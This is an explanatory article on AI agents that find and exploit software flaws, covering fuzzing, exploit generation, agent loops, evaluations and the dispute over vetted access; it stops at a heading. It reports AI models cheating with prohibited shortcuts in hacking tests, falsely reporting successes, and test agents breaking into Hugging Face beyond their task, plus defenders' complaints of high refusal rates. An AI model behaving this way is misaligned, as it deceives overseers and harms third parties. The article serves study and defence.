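# AI systems that generate cyberattacks, and the dispute over restricting them

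## What a cyberattack consists of, and what was automated before language models

AI systems that generate cyberattacks are language models, and programs built around them, that find flaws in software, write code to exploit those flaws, and in some tests carry an intrusion through a whole computer network without human help. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text and computer code from very large amounts of both. People who defend computers use the same abilities to find and fix flaws, so companies, researchers and governments disagree about who should have access. Some would give the strongest models to vetted defenders first, some would keep models and research open to everyone, some want binding government control, and some think the danger is overstated. Much of the dispute depends on which parts of an attack a machine can perform, and a few of those parts were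 automated long before language models existed.

### The stages of an intrusion

An imaginary engineering firm has a public website, a file server for staff drawings, and an internal network that links the office computers to the accounts and the backups. An outsider who wants the drawings, or money for not destroying them, begins by surveying the firm to learn which machines respond over the internet, what software and versions they run, and who works there. Much of this information is public, and the intruder has not yet broken into anything.

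Entry gives the intruder a foothold, meaning the ability to run programs on one of the firm's machines or to log in as one of its employees. The intruder can get in by exploiting a software flaw or, without one, by using a stolen password. The foothold is usually limited, since an ordinary account can open its owner's files and little else. The intruder therefore tries to gain more privileges, ideally those of an administrator, who can read everything on the machine, install software and switch off protections.

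The drawings may well be on another computer. To reach it, the intruder moves from machine to machine, taking control of more of them along the way, which practitioners call lateral movement. There the intruder copies the data out, or encrypts it and demands payment, or destroys it. Most of the harm comes at this last stage, so a firm that notices the intruder earlier can still avoid the worst damage.

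Real intrusions don't always follow this order. Intruders must survey again after capturing each new machine, and one who lands directly on the file server with full rights can skip two stages. But a program that excels at one stage can't necessarily carry out a whole attack, so researchers who test AI systems measure exploit writing and network intrusion separately.

### One flaw, from discovery to fix

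A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something the owner did not intend to allow. Suppose that for six years the program on the firm's file server has set aside a fixed amount of memory for each uploaded file's name without checking that the name fits. A name that is too long overwrites the neighbouring memory, where the program keeps data that controls what it does next. Programmers call this a buffer overflow.

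In March a researcher sends the server an absurdly long name and the program crashes. That input is a *proof of concept*, which shows that the vulnerability exists, or that an outsider can reach it, without giving an attacker useful control. The flaw is a *zero-day* because the software's maker does not yet know about it, and no fix exists. The researcher reports it, and in May the maker publishes a notice together with a *patch*, a software update that removes the vulnerability, here by rejecting names that are too long. The flaw is now a *known vulnerability*. In June a criminal writes an *exploit*, a program or input that uses the vulnerability to gain control or access, or to cause damage. The firm's only administrator installs the patch in July, so for some weeks the criminal can attack the firm through a flaw that the maker has already fixed.

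The March crash was still far from the June exploit. A crash shows that an outsider's data landed where it should not have, but an exploit has to put the right data in the right place, so that the program keeps running and does what the attacker wants. Some flaws never allow this. *AEG* (Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a program that copies twelve bytes into a space declared to hold ten. This is an error but probably harmless, because modern compilers round such spaces up and the extra bytes fit. Even when a flaw does allow control, the arrangement of memory differs between computers and with how someone starts the program. According to *AEG*, this is why most proof-of-concept exploits in popular security advisories do not work in practice without some modification.

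Operating systems add further defences. One stops the computer from executing anything in memory that a program can write to. Another randomises where code and data are placed in memory, so that an attacker cannot know where they are. Attackers have found ways around both, but they sometimes need a second vulnerability that reveals the memory layout.

Two counts give a rough idea of what share of bugs let an attacker take control of a program. *Automatic Exploit Generation*, a 2014 overview by a group at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a crude test of 1,168 programs from a standard Linux system. In about 13 minutes, the test found 52 distinct bugs, of which five would have let an attacker take control. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018), by David Brumley, a member of the same group, reports that an automatic analysis of 37,391 programs found 13,875 new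 bugs and produced 250 exploits that gave full command of a program, fewer than one for every fifty bugs. The 250 include only bugs the software could exploit, so a skilled person might have exploited more of them.

### Fuzzing and exploit generation

Finding crashes was the first part to be automated. Miller, Fredriksen and So, in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1990), fed random characters to the standard utility programs of the UNIX operating system and crashed between 25 and 33 percent of them on every version they tried. The method, which became known as *fuzzing*, requires no understanding of the program being tested, only the ability to try many inputs quickly. Later versions improved on purely random input by keeping the inputs that reached new parts of the code and varying those. Google (2017) reported that OSS-Fuzz, its continuous testing service for open-source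 software, had found more than 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, including 264 potential security vulnerabilities, and that it often found bugs within hours of a programmer introducing them.

If a program first checks for a password or a checksum, hardly any of a fuzzer's random inputs pass, and the code behind the check goes untested. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes three projects in which critical bugs survived years of fuzzing. In one of them, a widely used media library, a researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in 2024. When a fuzzer does find a bug, it produces only a crash, which is at best a proof of concept.

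Researchers who wanted to find more than crashes adopted symbolic execution, a technique from program verification. The analyser treats the input as an unknown, like *x* in algebra, and follows the program's instructions while collecting the conditions that each decision places on *x*. A separate program, called a solver, then looks for a value that meets all the conditions. This method can get past many of the checks that stop a fuzzer. However, each decision can double the number of routes to examine, and a program with loops can have an unlimited number of them.

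*Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, 2008) used a patch to narrow the search. Many patches add a check on the input, as the one for the file server did, and anyone who compares the two versions can learn from the new check where the flaw lies and which inputs were dangerous. Formally, the task is to find an input *x* such that φ(*P*(*x*)) = unsafe and φ(*P′*(*x*)) = safe, where *P* is the original program, *P′* is the patched version and φ is a rule that classifies each run as safe or unsafe. The researchers succeeded on all five Microsoft programs they tried, usually within minutes. They concluded that defenders should assume that anyone who has received a patch also has an exploit.

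Practitioners objected at once. Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) called the paper overstated because its "exploits" were not necessarily working ones, and argued that the method automated only one of many steps, and only in certain cases. The objection to the word is largely right, because Brumley and colleagues counted any input that broke the safety rule as an exploit. Four of their first five results only crashed or froze the target, which makes them proofs of concept in the sense used here. The researchers later gained control of three of those four programs, but only by repeating the attack until the memory layout suited it. The fifth result let an outsider read protected files. The method also relied on the patch adding a check, so it did not work where a maker fixed an overflow by enlarging the space instead.

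The 2011 system of Avgerinos and colleagues needed no patch and aimed at control from the start. It searched for an input ε that satisfies

Π_bug(ε) ∧ Π_exploit(ε) = true

where the first condition holds if the input makes the program violate memory safety, and the second if the program then hands control to code of the attacker's choosing. A proof of concept meets the first condition alone. The system produced 16 exploits for 14 open-source programs, in just under two minutes on average, and two of the 16 used zero-days.

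The system required the program's source code and handled two types of flaw. Its designers did not try to defeat the operating system's standard defences. For six of the 16 exploits, a person had to specify part of the input, for example that a mail program expects an address containing "@". Only two exploits worked across a network. The other 14 required an attacker who could already run programs or place files on the machine, so they belong to the stage of gaining privileges, not first entry.

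A successor called Mayhem did not need source code. Given the five exploitable bugs from the Linux test, it wrote exploits for four, each in under half a minute, and failed on the fifth because one unnecessary condition overwhelmed the solver. As of early 2013, according to *Automatic Exploit Generation*, such tools could handle programs the size of common Linux utilities, but web browsers and document readers, where the interesting bugs lie deep, were still too hard. Systems before 2016 mostly tried to produce a complete exploit in one step for one simple kind of overflow. In *PhD Thesis*, a summary of doctoral work on harder classes of flaw, Heelan thinks this design is unlikely to extend to more complex bugs, other kinds of software or machines with modern defences.

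### The Cyber Grand Challenge

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, tested these techniques in a public contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge. More than 100 teams entered, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016, which DARPA (2016) billed as the first all-machine hacking tournament. Each team's computer received programs that nobody outside the organisers had analysed. For about nine hours, without human intervention, it had to find flaws in the programs, attack the copies its opponents were running and patch its own. Teams lost points if a patch slowed a program or broke one of its functions.

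Mayhem won the $2 million first prize, despite a fault that kept it offline for most of the second half. The contest showed that a machine could go from an unknown program to an exploit and a patch unaided. But the machines proved vulnerabilities in only 20 of the 82 sets of programs the organisers fielded, mostly simple overflows, according to figures from Chris Eagle in *DARPA CGC Recap* (Stortz, 2017). *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) reports that the team's third-placed system found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but produced exploits for only 15, partly because of mistakes in the team's own software. The team also calculated that a competitor that connected its machine and then did nothing would have come third, ahead of Shellphish.

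The contest ran on an operating system that DARPA had built for it. The system offered programs seven basic services, where an ordinary one offers hundreds, and it had no file storage. Many members of Team Shellphish thought this simplicity was the main reason the contest was possible.

Mayhem then joined the annual contest for human teams and finished last of 15, with 72,047 points to the winner's 113,555. Brumley, whose company built Mayhem, says it was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days. He also says it once exploited, in a fraction of a second, a line of code that people had suspected was vulnerable but had failed to exploit. He thinks Mayhem lost because a machine looks only for the kinds of vulnerability that someone has programmed it to look for, whereas people invent new kinds.

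### What a language model adds

Language models loosen that limit. A model can read the file server's source code much as a human reviewer would and detect that nothing checks the length of the name, without anyone first writing a rule for that class of flaw. It can also read the manual, the maker's patch notice, and the error message from a failed attempt, and choose what to try next.

The finalists in DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025, used both older methods and language models. The contest used real C and Java software instead of purpose-built programs, and DARPA puts the code in the final at 54 million lines. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined the seven finalists' systems and found that five combined fuzzing with language models that picked out suspicious code and wrote inputs to trigger the fault. The other two relied on fuzzing to produce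 these inputs and used models in supporting roles. Fuzzing and language models helped each other. For example, a model's failed inputs still gave the fuzzer good starting points. The contest rewarded proofs of concept and patches, and did not require exploits that took control of the target.

An intruder inside the engineering firm's network works largely by reading files such as staff directories, configuration files and lists of passwords. The systems of 2008 to 2016 could do nothing with these. A language model that runs tools and reads their results in a loop, called an agent, can at least attempt every stage of an intrusion.

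## How an AI agent builds and carries out an attack

A language model on its own only produces text. If someone asks it how to get into the engineering firm's file server, it can describe an approach, but it can't try it or check whether the server runs the software that the approach depends on. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a model has no tools, no contact with a target and no lasting memory. Ordinary software around the model, called the scaffold, provides all three. The model and scaffold together make up the agent.

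### The loop

The scaffold starts each round by sending the model a description of the task, a list of the tools it may use and a record of what has happened so far. The model proposes an action, such as running a program or opening a file. The scaffold carries out the action on a real computer and adds the output, including any error messages, to the record. The model then reads the updated record and proposes the next action. This continues until the model signals that the task is done, a separate check confirms success, or the attempt uses up its budget.

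The loop is powerful because a result can change the plan. Suppose the model guesses that the file server mishandles long names. If so, a long enough name should crash it. If the server rejects the name, either the guess is wrong or some check is blocking the name, and a good next action would distinguish the two. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic searches for flaws this way. Its model reads a program's source code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to confirm or rule out the guess, and repeats this until it can either demonstrate a flaw or report that it found none. The opening instruction is one paragraph long, and the model found almost all of the flaws without further human help.

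To build an exploit, an agent uses the same loop to reach a series of intermediate goals. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley that divides the path from triggering a flaw to fully controlling a program into 16 capabilities. Software checks each capability, without a human or AI judge.

Hacking suits the loop because the agent can usually see within seconds whether an action worked, such as whether a server crashed or a login succeeded. For memory flaws like the one in the file server, a standard checking tool reports any access to memory that the program should not touch. Carlini and colleagues relied on this check when an earlier Anthropic model reported 112 bugs to the makers of the Firefox browser, all of them real. Designers of hacking tests also use automatic checks. They hide a secret string,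 the "flag", where only a successful intruder should be able to read it, and a program compares the agent's answer with the original.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested how much such a verdict helps. Most of them work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government. They let models submit repeated answers, and in half of the runs the models learned each time whether the answer was correct. On hard exam questions answered without tools, the extra submissions added 25.2 percentage points with the verdict and 9.3 without it. The verdict helped less in repairing software. It made no significant difference on command-line tasks, probably because the models could already see whether their programs ran. The comparison left out hacking, but a hacking agent also works at a command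 line and gets the same kind of response from the machine.

Developers can also use the verdict to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a person or program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Human scorers are slow and expensive, but a program that recognises a flag can score as many attempts as the developer can run. A simpler method trains the model to imitate only the successful attempts. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 project by Zhuo and colleagues, who trained agents on 486 runs with a confirmed flag and raised their scores by up to 11.6 percentage points. Milner and colleagues object that nobody examined how those runs had reached the flag, so the training may have rewarded shortcuts as well as attacks.

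A developer may produce a model that can hack without training it to. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview to write exploits, and that the ability came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy. This is plausible because ordinary programming also provides a checkable training signal, which is whether the code passes its tests.

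### An invented run

The run below is invented, but researchers have found the same kinds of mistakes in real transcripts. The engineering firm has built a copy of its network for testing and placed a marked file among the drawings. An agent starts outside the network with instructions to read that file.

In its first twenty rounds the agent surveys the firm's public machines and finds three that respond. It starts with the website, which looks old because the administrator forgot to change the version number at the foot of the page after an update. Six attempts fail, and each time the agent changes a small detail without questioning the version number. The seventh error message mentions a feature that the old version never had. The agent writes in its notes that the website is up to date and moves on to another machine.

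The agent gains limited access to that machine in round 60. It immediately reports success because it can now read files. The scaffold compares the report with the marked file, finds no match and sends the agent back to work. In round 75 the agent finds a password in a staff document, but has nowhere to use it yet. By round 130 the record has grown too long, so the scaffold replaces the early part with a summary that mentions the staff document but omits the password. As a result, when the agent reaches the file server and needs a password, it starts guessing.

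After fifteen wrong guesses, a rule in the scaffold stops the guessing and makes the model reread its notes, which include a reference to the staff document. The agent opens the document again, the password works, and in round 170 the contents of the file match.

Although none of the agent's good decisions was especially clever, it succeeded because an error message, an outside check and a limit on guessing exposed its mistakes before its budget ran out.

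### Notes, teams and budgets

The scaffold had to summarise because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Long records are also expensive, because the model rereads the record in every round. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each round adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 100,000 tokens in round 100 and about five million over all hundred rounds. A *token budget*, the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt, can therefore look very large. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 50 million tokens for each attempt at a hacking puzzle and 100 million on a *cyber range*, a simulated network for practising attacks. In their standard set-up, the scaffold summarised earlier rounds once the record passed 130,000 tokens. A bigger budget allows more rounds, which give the model more chances to notice and repair a mistake. Most of the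 models they tested on hacking tasks were still improving when the budget ran out.

Some scaffolds keep the full history outside the model and give the model only selected parts. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) tested one that splits the work between a planner, which uses an overview to pick the next task, and an executor, which is given little beyond that task. An ordinary program between them accepts a finding into the record only if it is an exact excerpt from real output, so the model can't enter a made-up finding.

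Several agents can also work in parallel. Carlini and colleagues had the model rate each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws, then assigned a separate agent to each file, starting with the highest rated. A final agent read the resulting reports and discarded trivial ones. About a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

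*CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) organised agents as a relay to attack a target with many entrances. One agent surveyed 40 web services, and teams then worked on several of them in parallel. The agents in each team took turns, each with a small budget, and left notes that included their failed attempts. A supervisor used these notes to write instructions for the next agent. After three agents had failed on a service, a critic could tell the team to change its approach. The best of six models captured only 11 of the 40 flags. In two further exercises, where a second service was hidden behind the first, every model made some progress, but none found more than two of the five flags.

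Such designs may add little once the model itself improves. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of five published systems on 104 web tasks. Penetration testing is breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The systems completed between 27 and 39 percent of the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and between 40 and 49 percent with the newer GPT-5, so the weakest system with the new model beat the strongest with the old one. The paper concludes that much of the scaffolding made up for weaknesses that newer models no longer have.

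### The arithmetic of long tasks

One of AISI's cyber ranges counts 32 steps from the first survey to the final goal. If an agent has to complete *n* steps in a row, and completes each with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the whole chain with probability

P = pⁿ

If an attack takes 32 steps and an agent has an independent 95 percent chance of succeeding at each one, it has about a 19 percent chance of completing the attack. At 99 percent per step, that chance rises to about 72.5 percent. The agent needs a success rate of nearly 98 percent per step to have an even chance of finishing.

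Now let the agent try each failed step once more. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, so

P = (1 − (1 − p)²)ⁿ

which for *p* = 95 percent and 32 steps gives about 92 percent. The agent is no better at any step than before, yet it now nearly always finishes. Compare an agent that has become perfect at one step and stayed at 95 percent on the other 31, with no retries. Its chance goes from 19 percent to 20. Over a long chain, recovering from errors is worth far more than brilliance at any one step.

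If an agent cannot do one of the steps an attack requires, the whole attack fails, however good the agent is at recovering from errors. Someone who can write an exploit that nobody else can write therefore still matters a great deal.

The formula also assumes that the second attempt is independent of the first, and often it isn't. Suppose that half of all first failures come from a wrong idea that also makes the second attempt fail. The chance of finishing then falls from 92 percent to about 43 percent. Being able to retry also doesn't help if the agent doesn't notice that it has failed. And on a real network, the first failure may alert a defender, who shuts the intruder out before a second attempt.

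Measurements broadly fit this picture. Deng and colleagues sorted failures by whether better tools and instructions could fix them. On web tasks of one to three steps, 68 percent were fixable. On a network of five machines, where an attack took five to ten steps, 79 percent were not, because the agent had the tools and knowledge but lost track of what it was doing. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more of the hacking puzzles and were more consistent across attempts at the puzzles they could solve. By the arithmetic above, even a small gain in consistency matters over 32 steps.

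### What the transcripts show

An agent leaves a complete record of its actions, so researchers can check how it reached its goal. Milner and colleagues checked the records for 1,056 flags captured by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In 72.9 percent of cases, the agent had carried out an attack. In another 10.9 percent, it had worked out the flag by reasoning that human reviewers accepted. The records showed neither in the remaining 16.2 percent, mostly because the flag was exposed and the agent could read it without attacking anything. In one run, the agent could not download the program it was supposed to examine, remarked that the challenge was well known, and produced the correct flag anyway. In another, it could not reach its target and found the organisers' published solution online.

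Exploit tests have a milder version of the problem. Cheng and colleagues describe one in which Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but used the intended flaw for only 157 of them. A real attacker would not care about the difference, but a tester who wants to know whether the model can exploit a particular flaw can count only those 157.

According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model that the institute checked for explicitly prohibited shortcuts attempted them in some of its hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The rate did not consistently rise or fall with model capability. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, so AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a score.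 It believes that its published results contain no such shortcuts.

An agent may also report a success that never happened. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Assistant to Agent*, gave three published systems 20 known vulnerabilities to exploit and read all 360 runs. The systems reported 132 successes, of which 69 were valid. In one of the other 63, a server had returned an error and the system carried on as if it had gained control. *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) describes the opposite mistake, in which agents that had already broken in concluded that they had failed and took a detour that roughly doubled the length of the run. The models that Yu and colleagues used, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, are well behind those of late 2026, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents. But a check outside the agent, like the one in the invented run, catches a false report whichever model the agent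 uses.

Researchers disagree about how far lost context explains the failures. Deng and colleagues coded 200 failed runs and found forgotten information in 18 percent, typically a password that the agent had discovered early and no longer had when it needed it. In *Staying on the Attack Path*, agents on long tasks lost track of which machine they were on and searched their own computer for the flag. Better notes should help if forgetting is the main obstacle, but when Lovelace and colleagues added them to two systems, neither solved more targets. In the older system, the notes nearly tripled the time the model spent reasoning in each round. This is weaker evidence against forgetting as the main obstacle than it looks, because the newer system showed no forgetting for the notes to correct. It solved all three of its targets with or without them and never repeated a survey it had already made.

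Lovelace and colleagues reviewed three stalled runs from the older system, and in all three the agent had fixated on one approach. In one of them it had already found the password but mistook something else for it and spent about ten rounds guessing. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. In 66.7 percent of failed runs the agent repeated something that had already failed, and in 56 percent it drifted into side issues. One agent kept making the same edit to a file after an explicit warning not to. Moving from GPT-4.1 to the newer GPT-5.1 cut the share of failed runs with repeated mistakes from 76 to 39 percent in one system but raised it from 52 to 82 percent in another.

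An agent can also fail by never committing to anything. Lovelace and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 three times against a longer target, and it never gained a foothold. Each run used up its budget on 56 to 59 small tasks, nearly all of them surveys and tests of the same two entry points. In two of the runs, the agent never tried to exploit anything. Its records were intact, so forgetting can't explain this. Three runs are few, but they fit Deng and colleagues' view that agents can't judge how hard a path will be, and so give up too late or never begin. When Deng and colleagues added an estimate of difficulty to the planning, the rate of such failures fell from 58 to 27 percent.

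### What people still supply

Someone has to choose the target, state the goal and build or install the scaffold. Some tasks need little more human input. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. A human plan still helps on longer tasks. In *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026), agents had to move from machine to machine through a small office network. They completed more of the steps with a plan written by experts than with their own. They still failed often because they mistyped commands or mishandled passwords, and sometimes because the test systems were unstable.

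People also judge the results. Anthropic pays security professionals to confirm reports before it passes them on to the software's maker. In a sample of 198 reports, these reviewers gave exactly the same severity rating as the model 89 percent of the time and came within one level of it 98 percent of the time, according to Carlini and colleagues. But reviewing takes scarce labour. When AISI tested the security of one of its own computing environments, only its most experienced engineers could pick out the important reports. Having a model analyse the source code was easy to set up but took more human time than any other method in the test.

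## The case for giving the strongest models to vetted defenders first

Anthropic and OpenAI argue that the people who maintain and protect important software should get the most capable hacking models before the general public does. Both companies do this through *vetted access*, giving a model, or a less restricted version of it, only to users whose identity and purpose they have checked. They reason that if one developer's model becomes much better at finding and exploiting flaws, and rivals will soon match it, defenders have a limited time to use such a model while most attackers can't. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the company's restricted release as "an urgent attempt to put these capabilities to work for defensive purposes". OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) warns that defenders have "a narrowing window to prepare".

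### The argument for a head start

The argument depends on the newest models being far better at exploitation than earlier ones. Anthropic's evidence in April 2026 was Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and wrote working exploits far more often than the company's previous best model. One flaw had sat for 16 years in a widely used video library, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. But Anthropic was describing its own product, and outsiders could check little of what it said because more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched and therefore secret. Carlini and colleagues admitted the difficulty and published cryptographic hashes of some undisclosed findings. Once a finding is released, its hash can prove that Anthropic had the document in April and that nobody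 has altered it since, but it can't prove that the flaw was serious.

Government tests have since made this premise much harder to doubt. In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute switched off the safeguards on two OpenAI models, and both solved a simulated company network in which the designers had planted no way in.

The companies also expect rivals to catch up within months, and so far they have been right. In December 2025 OpenAI judged that its GPT-5.2-Codex had not reached "High", the lower of its two thresholds for hacking ability. By September 2026, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI had a model that reached the higher threshold. Google launched Gemini 4 Argon that September and also gave vetted defenders access first (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*).

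Rivals that catch up this quickly are also a problem for the argument. Anthropic itself says that defending the world's infrastructure might take years, while models are likely to advance substantially in a few months, so the head start will end long before the work does. The reply is that defenders gain something even if they don't finish. If a browser's maker fixes a flaw in May, nobody can use that flaw against an updated browser in September, however good the attackers' models are by then. The companies that caught up also restricted their own models, which lengthens the head start as long as every leading developer does the same.

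Defenders must also be able to use the time that early access gives them. Carlini and colleagues base their optimism on the history of fuzzing. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people worried that attackers would find flaws faster. Attackers did, but fuzzing became a routine part of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to follow the same course, with programmers eventually removing bugs before releasing code. They concede that attackers could gain more in the short term "if frontier labs aren't careful about how they release these models".

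The weakest part of the case is that finding a flaw doesn't fix it, so how much Glasswing's members have fixed matters more than how much they have found. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. Anthropic's reviewers and its donations to open-source security groups help maintainers, but they don't add many people who can write and test patches. Five months is a useful interval for a browser maker with a security team and automatic updates, but a short one for a volunteer who maintains a library in the evenings. It is shorter still if the library's users, like the engineering firm's administrator, are slow to install the fix.

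Finally, a general release would remove the defenders' head start. Attackers would get the model on the same day, and they would need only one unpatched flaw, while defenders would have to fix them all. But a developer can also release a model to everyone and block dangerous requests. Anthropic planned for this from the start, saying in April that it eventually wanted customers to use models of this class at scale, once it had safeguards that could detect and stop the most dangerous outputs. It said it would test those safeguards on a less capable model first, and it released a public model of this class in June. Since then, the companies have mostly withheld certain uses of their strongest models from the public rather than the models themselves. The case for vetted access now depends on whether those safeguards work.

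### Project Glasswing and its successors

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it gave the model to the members of Project Glasswing. The project's outside members at launch were the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports free software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and let them use the model to examine open-source programs as well as their own.

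Members were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their most important systems, including by penetration testing. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Members agreed to share information with one another where they could, and Anthropic committed to reporting publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. It also gave $2.5 million to two open-source security projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many widely used free programs.

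In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to the news site VKTR, they are the same underlying model and differ in who may use them and for what. Anyone can use Fable 5, but if an automatic filter flags a request, such as one for certain kinds of help with hacking or biology, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happens in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic lifted some of the safeguards for Mythos 5 and, in collaboration with the US government, offered it to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Both models cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

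A programmer who wants a long piece of software written therefore gets nearly everything the strongest model can do, while a security researcher outside the programme who asks whether a flaw is exploitable may get an answer from the older model. In October, Anthropic replaced the original arrangement with a programme of three access tiers, and qualifying security professionals can apply for the one that suits their work. Glasswing's members move into the Specialized Access tier.

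### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's restrictions follow from its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous abilities in its models, first published in December 2023. A model reaches High for hacking if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected target. It reaches Critical if it can write, without human intervention, working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal.

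On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model still in development. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating. In expert-led tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working exploits.

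The definition leaves room for judgement, because it does not specify how many systems are "many" or what counts as "hardened". Riley reports that neither Astra nor a later specialised model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges, yet OpenAI rates both Critical. Other companies' thresholds have the same weakness. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several leading developers, finds little agreement on what good security means or on how much help to an attacker is "significant". OpenAI chose the stricter reading of its rule and delayed a product as a result, but another company could read similar words differently.

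A capability threshold also doesn't determine who may use a model. The Next Web raised this objection in August, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for vetted users. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent. Both models are rated High because the rating measures what a model can do, and most of the difference between them is in how often they refuse. So the protection comes from the checks on users, which the thresholds don't describe.

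Vetting users also doesn't help if a model goes beyond its instructions. In July, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing a task OpenAI had set them. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, and it now treats misuse by people and unauthorised action by models as separate dangers. It trained GPT-6 Cyber, its fourth specialised hacking model of the year, to attack only targets that a researcher has permission to attack. In a test that surrounded a hard task with easy but forbidden targets, the new model went out of bounds in 0.07 percent of runs, compared with 5.51 percent for its predecessor.

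### How OpenAI released Astra

GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3, first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's vetted access programme. Paying customers and developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), so vetted users had only a very short head start on the model itself. The public version helps with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for flaws, but Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that OpenAI blocked it from creating exploits.

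Even this short interval was gone when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17. Paying users and developers got both models the same day (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). In a document published with the release, OpenAI rated both models Critical, its highest danger level (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI now sells them for everyday work and relies on safeguards to restrict the most dangerous uses to vetted customers.

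Daybreak has two tiers, Blue for ordinary defensive work and Red for penetration testing and exploit development. In late November, OpenAI gave these terms:

| Model | Without Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
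| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

OpenAI said in September that Blue members would get Astra for advanced security work after a small group of testers. Nearly three months later, under its published terms, most members still had the same Astra as everyone else. OpenAI warned that its monitoring would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to security, and this applies to those members as well as the public. A defenders-first policy can therefore leave many approved defenders with a model that refuses part of their job. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had already complained of high refusal rates across the leading models.

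### Who chooses the defenders

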